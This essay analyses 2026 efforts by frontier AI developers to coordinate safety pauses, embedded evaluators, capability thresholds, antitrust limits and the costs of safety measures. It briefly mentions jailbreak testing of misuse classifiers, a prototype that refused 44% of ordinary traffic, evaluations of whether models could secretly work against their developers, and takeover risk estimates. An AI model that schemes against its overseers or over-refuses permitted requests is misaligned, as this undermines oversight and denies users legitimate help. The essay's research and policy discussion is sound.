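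Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the essay describes other costly steps, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on 9 November, so the pause did not stop all sales of new models.

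Holding back a release does little to slow research inside the company. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them around 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR found these informal self-reports very hard to interpret, but they show why a model can speed up development before any customer has it.

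Anthropic addresses this internal use by waiting 14 days before a new model can help improve future ones. The wait applies to any model that "advances the frontier", and it could matter more than its length suggests, because Anthropic seems to have finished such a model every one or two months between July and October. At that pace, two weeks is a quarter to half of the time before the next one. But safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides what qualifies. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay mentions nobody who checks the 14 days or publishes a log of which projects used the new model.

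### From the employees' letter to Amodei's first essay

Staff at rival companies had asked for a way to slow down together before either chief executive did. In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that automated AI research could accelerate development beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

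Counts from 28 July, when the letter had slightly fewer signatures, showed 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, including DeepMind. These were 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of each company's staff, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. A substantial number of Meta employees signed, but xAI was conspicuously absent. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz thinks the wording was about the strongest that so many people would accept. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, thought the letter still understated the danger.

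The letter is good evidence that many people at competing developers wanted a joint slowdown to be possible, but weaker evidence that they would accept one, since a company gives up very little by preparing the option.

Amodei asked for more on 12 September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*, he proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The developers would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and finally try to extend the effort worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

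Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk replied that "Dario is right", according to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed the call to slow down. Two days later Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping. ETV Bharat reported that month that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited his own company's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that a company can slow down when it needs to without waiting for rivals, but it doesn't show that a company would accept a delay long enough for rivals to overtake it.

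### Evaluators inside the companies

By December, companies had begun to carry out only one part of the September exchange, the pledge on embedded evaluators. An outside evaluator with good access could confirm whether a pause took place.

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

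METR's arrangement is closer to what Amodei promised. By 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

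OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says their access is nothing like an employee's.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
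| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, and restrictions on contact with staff |
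| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

None of OpenAI's four evaluators has access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired thought the company was retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation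 exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Anthropic has therefore largely carried out its pledge with METR, though its other evaluators have much less access. OpenAI has started useful work, but it falls well short of what Altman said. Mowshowitz also notes that none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which an outsider would need to confirm a pause.

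### Pachocki's thresholds and the statements of 30 November

A joint slowdown also needs a common point where everyone stops. On 6 September Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns until developers had shared safety standards. On 22 November he proposed that developers agree on a capability limit and commit not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which searches a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

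Pachocki wants to base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token, and the average loss over a test text is the log-perplexity. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's log-perplexity figures as 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from about 37% (e^−0.99) to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 (around 50%) but does not know what they will be.

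The figures show that an agreed limit would have to fall within a narrow range. They come from OpenAI's private code, so outsiders can't verify them and rivals can't measure their own models on the same text. A neutral organisation could solve this by keeping a common test text secret and running it on every developer's model. Even with such a test, Pachocki acknowledges, a model can become more capable by reasoning step by step without its perplexity falling. Pachocki wants other measurements as well, because a developer could build much more dangerous systems while staying within the limit.

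Pachocki's proposal named neither an initial limit nor a date, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026), and no other developer had publicly agreed to it when he published it. OpenAI did publish its perplexity figures, although Pachocki conceded that this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Altman endorsed the proposal.

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human capabilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. They also asked other leading developers to join OpenAI in promising never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. The statement specified no numerical limits, timetable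 or enforcement body.

### Whether any company slowed because a rival had agreed to

There is no good evidence that any company paused or delayed in response to a rival. Anthropic withheld Mythos months before the employees' letter. OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents, and the company said on 30 November that it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic attributed its January delay to its own safety requirements. The clearest response to a rival was Altman's promise on evaluators, which committed OpenAI to openness but not to any delay.

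One company's slowdown could still have made another's easier without any agreement. Dearnaley suggests, as a guess about Anthropic's motives, that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic was now giving up. In the game between two developers, this would reduce m, the market position a developer loses when it takes safety measures and its rival does not.

These cases show that developers will sometimes delay a model on their own, especially after an embarrassing incident. The delays with a known length lasted between two weeks and about four months, far less than an open-ended halt to solve a hard safety problem. The cases don't show that agreements fail, because no company had offered its rivals a firm, dated commitment to stop at a particular point.

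### Reasons to doubt the delays

Google kept releasing new models. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google said ranked first on an index of coding agents. Neon came out three weeks after Anthropic disclosed its delay to investors, and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call for pacing. But Google must have started work on Neon well before Anthropic's disclosure. The date Google starts training its next model would be a fairer test of whether it would delay as Anthropic had, but outsiders can't see that. The releases do show that a competitor could win Anthropic's customers while Anthropic waited.

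Anthropic was also moving quickly. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei published his September essay. The delay could still be real, since a company can sell finished models while delaying the next one, but "slowing down" described a single training run better than it described the company.

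Investors did not seem worried, though the share price movements do not isolate the effect of a delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors did not see six weeks as a cost, but it admits that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. Investors had also known about a delay of more than a month since the October prospectus, so the rise can't have been their first reaction to it. In September, by contrast, shares in AI-related companies fell on the first trading day after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

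The hardest objection to answer is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and outsiders may not see when pretraining starts. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. METR's dates make this plausible, since Anthropic had finished three models by October.

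A false statement in a prospectus exposes a company to lawsuits, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Employees would also know if the delay was a pretence, and some might speak out. These checks are partial, and METR's staff inside Anthropic could provide a much better one by comparing the original plan with records of computer use and publishing what they found. That would confirm the delay, but it wouldn't show whether Anthropic would have delayed without a safety reason.

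### Which steps of a coordinated pause exist

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI, describes a five-step scheme in which developers would all pause related work if one of them discovered a dangerous capability. The events of 2026 match some of these steps better than others.

| Step in the 2023 scheme | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers test models for dangerous capabilities | The leading developers do this, and the EU requires evaluation of the most capable models |
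| A developer pauses if its model fails | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor safety tests, but no common test decides what counts as failure |
| It notifies other developers, and they pause too | Companies have announced some problems publicly, but no rival is known to have paused in response |
| Researchers analyse the danger and developers add safeguards | Companies do this themselves, with some outside investigations |
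| Work resumes only when models meet safety thresholds | Each company decides when to resume, and Pachocki's common thresholds are only a proposal |

Alaga and Schuett also describe four ways to run the scheme. Pausing could be voluntary and rely on public pressure, the developers could agree to pause, a shared auditor could test all their models, or a law could require it. The pauses of 2026 were voluntary, but METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is a start towards a shared auditor. Neither company has promised to stop if METR finds a serious problem at the other.

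### The antitrust obstacle

Alaga and Schuett singled out antitrust law as an obstacle to their scheme, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, raised the same problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. If rival oil producers agree to pump less, customers pay more, and courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the producers' motives. If AI developers agreed to postpone their next models, customers would wait longer for better products, and the developers would face less pressure to cut the price of existing ones.

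Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own. If several companies slow down at the same time, that alone isn't enough to allege an agreement, since the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a plaintiff must allege more than parallel conduct. Asking rivals to join in is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, because its chief executive had invited a rival to stop competing on price during a public call with investors. A public essay about catastrophic risk is very different from an offer to fix prices, but a promise to slow down if competitors do has a similar form.

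*Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026, brought the antitrust question to court six days after Amodei's first essay. To win under Section 1, a plaintiff has to prove that the companies had an agreement. OpenAI's statement that it paused without knowing what others were doing would help a defendant. The lack of coordination disappoints advocates of a joint slowdown, but it is the companies' best legal protection.

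Good intentions are a weak antitrust defence once competitors have agreed to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the law does not let competitors decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous.

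Much safety cooperation probably needs no antitrust exemption, and some people think none of it does. Developers can share information about threats, design common tests and hire the same auditor while still competing on price and release dates. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law was not, and should not be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Companies may also lobby together for a law, which covers the request in the employees' letter. But in December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies to rely on older court decisions and case-by-case advice.

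Pachocki's thresholds are a harder case. Developers could defend them as a technical safety standard, especially if an independent body set the limit, applied it to everyone and raised it once safeguards improved. A court might instead see an agreement among the largest companies not to build better products. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer does not bind private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses. A sympathetic administration therefore could not fully protect a voluntary agreement to slow down, but legislation could, either by exempting such agreements or by requiring the delay itself.

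## How large the costs borne so far have been

Legislators who want to require a delay, or to exempt a joint delay from antitrust law, need some idea of what it would cost the companies. Researchers also need cost estimates to decide whether a technique is too expensive for one developer to adopt alone. Most of the costs can be measured on one of three scales: the share a measure adds to a model's computing bill, the time a company takes to earn an equal amount, and points on an index of AI capability. Many of the figures come from Anthropic, which has published tests of its safeguards and had to disclose its accounts before selling shares.

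### What misuse classifiers add to the computing bill

Anthropic's classifiers screen conversations for help with weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model. They used two classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. One checked requests and the other checked answers as Sonnet wrote them. They estimated the cost by applying a price per token to a random sample of queries from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and assuming an efficient implementation.

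The guarded model blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, a figure based on only about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000.

The paper's best-known result came from an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a commercial product. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak for it, a method that works on nearly every question in a field, and failed. Sharma and colleagues later applied their improved method to the same subjects, which included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, and refusals fell to about 1.74%. That is still more than four times the figure for chemical weapons alone, so the loss of capability seems to grow with the range of subjects a classifier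 covers.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a two-stage system that needs much less computation. First, a linear probe checks every conversation with a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe sends suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the traffic, to a full classifier that examines the request and answer together. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) had found that such probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model with almost no extra computation.

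The 2026 paper reports that the new system's overhead is 3.5% of the previous system's overhead, not 3.5% of the model's compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the absolute overhead at roughly 1% if the company applied the system to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The fall from the previous system's 23.7% to 1% is not a direct comparison, because the first test guarded a different model, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute. Still, 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, so the 3.5% and 1% figures are consistent.

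The new system also refuses few harmless requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran it for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would have done without letting it act. It flagged 0.05% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the paper's own version of the previous system. Anthropic's reported drop of 87% is measured against the original classifiers.

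The cheaper system does not seem to offer less protection. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous system. At the old rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The test is therefore better evidence that the new system is at least as strong as the old one than that it is stronger.

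The saving is large in dollar terms. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. A 23.7% overhead on that total would have been about $4.5 billion, and a 1% overhead about $190 million. Both figures are upper limits, because much of the spending went on training models, and classifiers don't add to training costs.

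Leike had guessed that a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. By that standard, classifiers went from prohibitive to competitive in about a year, without any agreement between rivals. Anthropic had also deployed classifiers in May 2025, before it published the more efficient design, so it was probably willing to accept more than 1% overhead for a time. High overhead in a first prototype is therefore weak evidence that a technique depends on coordination. But the overhead fell here because the probe reused computation the model was already doing, and because few conversations look like requests for weapons. Neither saving is available for a measure that holds back a whole model.

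### Compliance costs

Disclosure laws mostly take staff time, and the organisations that described this burden in California had a stake in how large it appeared. Neither Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 nor the California Chamber of Commerce's objections to it amounts to a compliance budget. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's $600 billion figure estimates the federal government's gain from displacing state laws, and it can't be used to calculate a frontier developer's compliance costs.

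Suppose a developer employs 50 people to write safety frameworks, assess risks and answer regulators in California, New York and Brussels, at $1 million each including overheads. That $50 million would have been 0.4% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, which were $12.65 billion according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). It would be less than 0.1% of the company's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. For a developer with revenue just above $500 million, where SB 53's main duties begin, the same team would cost about 10% of revenue. A smaller company could probably manage with fewer people, but some of the work takes much the same effort whatever the company's size.

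Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests two ways to limit this burden. A developer could write one safety analysis for a broad category of models instead of one for each release. Whoever runs the system should also try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Anthropic has an interest in the first suggestion because it releases models often.

The EU Code of Practice may burden developers more through delays than through salaries. If a developer used to testing a model in one week, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could do nothing else during the Code's 20 working days for evaluation, it would lose three extra weeks. In practice, it can finish the product and prepare the launch during that time, so the actual delay should usually be shorter. SB 1047 would have been harder to plan for, because its ban on unreasonably risky releases had no time limit.

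### Fines measured in revenue

In May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year. At that rate it took in $1 million, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, in about 11 minutes. The $47 billion is a run rate, which scales revenue from a recent short period up to a year, so booked revenue is a better basis for the comparison. Anthropic booked $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express, or about $184 million a day.

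| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic needed to earn it, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| SB 1047, first violation, for a model that took $1 billion of computing power | $100 million | 13 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue | $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of 2026 revenue if the fourth quarter matches the third | $1.5 billion | 8 days |

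For a company with steady revenue, a fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. But the EU calculates the maximum fine from the previous financial year, and Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was only $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Anthropic had since grown so quickly that the maximum fine equaled less than one day's revenue. If growth slows, the maximum will equal more days' revenue.

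In the game between two developers, a penalty changes behaviour only if its expected value exceeds c + m − a, where c is the safety cost, m is the lost market position and a is the developer's own expected loss from accidents. Suppose Anthropic could launch a model a week earlier by skipping a required test. Its revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. If the delay cost 1% of that in testing and lost sales, c + m would be $13 million. If a is zero, a $1 million fine would be far too small, even if regulators were certain to notice the breach. An EU fine based on 2025 revenue would be enough even if the Commission caught only one breach in four, because the expected penalty would be about $34 million, but it would not be enough if the delay cost more than about 2.7% of a week's revenue.

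A company might also hold back for fear of an accident. Anthropic would run the test even without a fine if skipping it created an expected loss to the company of $13 million or more. But the lost sales could be much larger than 1%. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of one quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Anthropic has also committed to paying for huge amounts of computing capacity whether or not customers want it, so losing a sale would not reduce its costs by much.

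A court order or a ban on sales is a more serious threat than these fines. If the Commission made Anthropic withdraw, worldwide, a model that brought in half of its revenue, the company would lose about $92 million a day, and within a day and a half its losses would exceed the fine based on 2025 revenue. An order that covered only Europe would cost less. A regulator that can credibly threaten to keep a model off the market may therefore be able to enforce an expensive safety measure, but one that can only collect fines of $1 million per violation almost certainly can't.

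A shortage of money does not explain why companies hesitate over safety costs. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and WPXI reports that the share sale in November raised another $81 billion. Anthropic could easily afford the classifiers and the compliance staff, and Mowshowitz thinks it plays down in the prospectus how much it is willing to spend on safety. Its warning to investors was about losing ground to less cautious rivals.

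### Delay in index points

Lost competitive ground is harder to price than computing. One way to measure it is with the Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmark scores into a single scale. Epoch AI estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year, and an update with data up to September 2026 put the rate at 14. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

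At 15 points a year, OpenAI's two-week training pause was worth up to 0.6 points, and Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model was worth up to 1.7. At the newer rate, those figures are 0.5 and 1.6. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, a delay worth about 5 points, or nearly a third of the gap between GPT-5 and Astra.

These costs can matter even though they look small, because leads at the frontier are short. Epoch AI found that between February 2024 and June 2026 the top model kept its place for a median of about seven weeks. A six-week delay could use up most of that time. If Anthropic led by three months, which is within the range Amodei gives for the American companies, six weeks would use up almost half of its lead. Epoch AI also estimates, according to Yeni Şafak, that freely downloadable models trail the leading commercial ones by about four months, which is roughly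 the length of the Mythos delay.

The conversion into points assumes that a company's progress stops during a delay, which is rarely true. A company that withholds a release can still use the model for its own research. One that postpones pretraining can use the computing power to improve existing models or serve customers, and may make up some of the time later. The point figures are therefore best treated as upper limits on the progress lost to a single delay.

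Repeated delays could be more damaging. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A rule that kept each new model out of research for 60 to 90 days would therefore slow work that Anthropic considers essential. At the historical pace, each delay would mean losing 2.5 to 3.7 points if research stopped, but less in practice because researchers could continue with older models.

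Anthropic's revenue is a rough check on whether delay loses customers. The company held back Mythos for most of the second quarter, yet its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.56 billion in the second. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, after Mythos 5 had come out, though that was still an increase of more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality, and also mentions claims that demand is lower in those months.

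This doesn't prove that the Mythos delay cost nothing, because revenue might have grown faster without it. A company that is selling all its computing capacity also loses little by withholding another product, so a similar delay could cost more when capacity is plentiful. But existing customers increased their spending roughly ninefold over the year to September, according to the retention figure Financial Express reports. That is evidence against the fear that customers will leave as soon as a rival has a better model, at least while the whole market is growing this fast.

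### What a coordination-dependent technique might cost

The costs of the measures that most clearly need coordination are also the hardest to estimate. One such measure is security against theft by states, which Anthropic would not promise alone. Its cost depends partly on how many rivals join a common regime. Nobody knows how long such security would take to build, so a company that promised to wait for it would be accepting a delay with no upper limit.

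To measure the cost of using a non-agentic system such as Scientist AI instead of an agent, researchers would need to build both from the same underlying model and give them the same jobs. People would carry out the non-agentic system's recommendations, and the researchers would compare the quality of the work, the computing cost and the hours of human labour. Scientist AI was still a research plan in 2025, so there was no finished system to compare.

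The refusal rates of Anthropic's classifiers can't replace that comparison, because they measure how often a system declines a narrow class of requests, while a non-agentic system would not act at all. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic shows how much a safeguard can reduce usefulness when its designers put robustness first. Later versions refused far less, so the first result can be misleading.

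If half of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who wanted an agent to complete a job, giving up those sales would reduce revenue by about $34 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. The true share could be higher or lower, and some of those customers might still pay for advice. But even a tenth of that loss, $3.4 billion, would be many times the cost of the 50-person compliance team.

Coordination would recover only part of this cost. If every developer stopped selling agents, Anthropic would no longer lose those customers to rivals, but many of them would pay less for a system that only advised them, because they would still have to do the work themselves. In the game, an agreement would remove m but leave a large c. Developers would accept such an agreement only if they thought the danger to themselves was greater than c, so a government would probably have to impose it.

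Using the non-agentic system as a guardrail could be far cheaper. If it cost as much to run as the agent it supervised, checking every action would double the computing bill. If a cheap probe could select the 5.5% of actions that needed checking, as in Anthropic's classifier, the bill would rise by about 5.5%. This assumes dangerous actions are as easy to pick out as questions about weapons, which may be optimistic, because an agent can do serious damage through a series of steps that each look harmless.

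### The costs by size

Whether a burden has a limit seems to matter as much as its size. Companies accepted delays of several months if they could decide when the delays ended, but governors and developers rejected duties that could have held back a model's release indefinitely.

The table lists the costs roughly from smallest to largest. The point figures assume that progress runs at 15 points a year and stops during a delay.

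| Safety cost | Rough size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports under SB 53 | Under 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for the imagined 50-person team | Borne under law |
| Misuse classifiers, 2026 design | About 1% of the cost of running a model | Borne alone |
| OpenAI's pause in some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, up to 0.6 points | Borne alone |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nearly three weeks, up to 0.8 points | Borne under law, by Anthropic only |
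| Evaluations under the EU Code of Practice | Four weeks, up to 1.2 points if nothing overlaps | Signatories have agreed to it under the EU's AI Act |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | At least six weeks, up to 1.7 points | Being borne alone, until January at the earliest |
| Waiting before a new model can help improve others | 60 to 90 days, up to 3.7 points per model | Never tried at this length, though Anthropic is trying 14 days |
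| Holding back Mythos | About four months, up to 5 points | Borne alone |
| SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases | No upper limit | Refused, by Newsom's veto |
| Waiting for a strong safety case and security against states | No upper limit | Refused as an unconditional promise by Anthropic |
| A joint halt until safeguards catch up | No upper limit | Never tried |
| Selling only non-agentic systems | $34 billion a year if half of Anthropic's revenue depends on agents | Never tried by a frontier developer |

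## What the record implies for choosing safety research

A safety researcher can work on a competitive technique or on a stronger one that depends on coordination. The better choice depends partly on whether rivals will ever share a large safety cost. The events of 2023 to 2026 may settle little about that, because nobody required all the serious rivals to bear one. Some people conclude from these events that research has to produce techniques that need no agreement, while others think binding limits are coming within reach.

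### The case for techniques that need no agreement

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, thinks safety policies should aim for "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his personal account of the rewrite, he says that if a safeguard burdens a company heavily and reduces risk only modestly, he expects employees to follow the letter of the rule and neglect its purpose. He also fears that such safeguards will cause a backlash against safety work in general. He wants to limit business pain for these reasons, not because he values profit for its own sake.

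Karnofsky draws on what he saw at Anthropic. The company built strong defences against jailbreaks, which he thinks it would not have done without an ambitious but achievable public target. The old policy also seemed to require Anthropic to protect its model weights from states once its models became capable enough. Its leaders thought the models could reach that point within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready except a pause, potentially for years, or something close to one. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make small improvements and hope the deadline stayed far off. He also felt pressure not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements.

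Karnofsky hopes that the achievable targets will lead to regulation. If companies adopt more safety measures that do not slow them down, legislators can gradually make those measures compulsory. He does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the game between two developers, such companies expect to lose too little from accidents to have a reason to coordinate.

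Greenblatt (2025) reaches similar priorities in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* by estimating how much time for safety work different levels of political will would allow. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and the US government acting alone might provide one to three. A leading company could use its own lead of two to nine months. With less support, a small team inside a company would have to work with limited computing power. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with international cooperation and 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort. Even so, he recommends concentrating on the two cases that depend on people inside the companies. The longest delay so far, Anthropic's four months with Mythos, falls within his range for a company using its lead, although a company that holds back a release does not necessarily spend the delay on safety work.

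Paul Christiano gave a more general reason for pessimism in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. If handing work to AI systems is very efficient and no alternative comes close, people may have no good way to opt out even when they worry about the results, which he thought might be "a very hard coordination problem". He meant taking work back from AI systems that already do it, but the same reasoning applies to replacing agents with a non-agentic system that only advises. Christiano made the argument before any of the pledges and laws existed, so it neither depends on their failures nor gains support from them.

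In an earlier essay, quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky called responsible scaling policies an opportunity for wide agreement that pausing under certain conditions would be good. In 2026 he wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. These statements can both be true, because agreement on conditional pauses could have led to a law, but he clearly expected less from that agreement by 2026. He is also an Anthropic employee defending a change he pushed for, which is a reason to check his predictions against later events.

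### The case for relying on coordination

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, became more hopeful in 2026. He and his colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and let each other check that they have. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised his argument for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, stress that the plan is a proposal, not a prediction. It calls for roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

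On a Lawfare podcast in August, the host said Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% after the attack on Hugging Face. He had also cut his estimate of the chance that the United States simply races ahead, from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures. He also called the employees' July letter "really encouraging", because both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

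These changes are modest. The odds of Plan A rose by about a quarter, from 0.176 (15 to 85) to 0.220 (18 to 82). The probability of racing fell by 10 percentage points, while that of Plan A rose by only 3. The other 7 presumably went to outcomes such as slowing down by a few months while staying ahead of China, so even this hopeful update was mostly a move towards short delays.

Amodei's requests changed more. In a January 2026 essay, he thought transparency laws were the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Quartz describes the essay's proposals as narrow and incremental, and reports his warning that careless overreach would provoke a backlash. By 30 November he wanted a law that could stop companies training a model until its safeguards caught up. Yet he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", WPXI reports. He is asking rivals to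 share a limited slowdown, which does not support research that would need a permanent halt.

Some promises had also become law, as supporters of company safety frameworks had predicted. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano argued that these frameworks would show legislators what was feasible and make serious precautions seem legitimate. He said he would have significant reservations about the frameworks if he expected them to make regulation harder. Williams and Freund report that the frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

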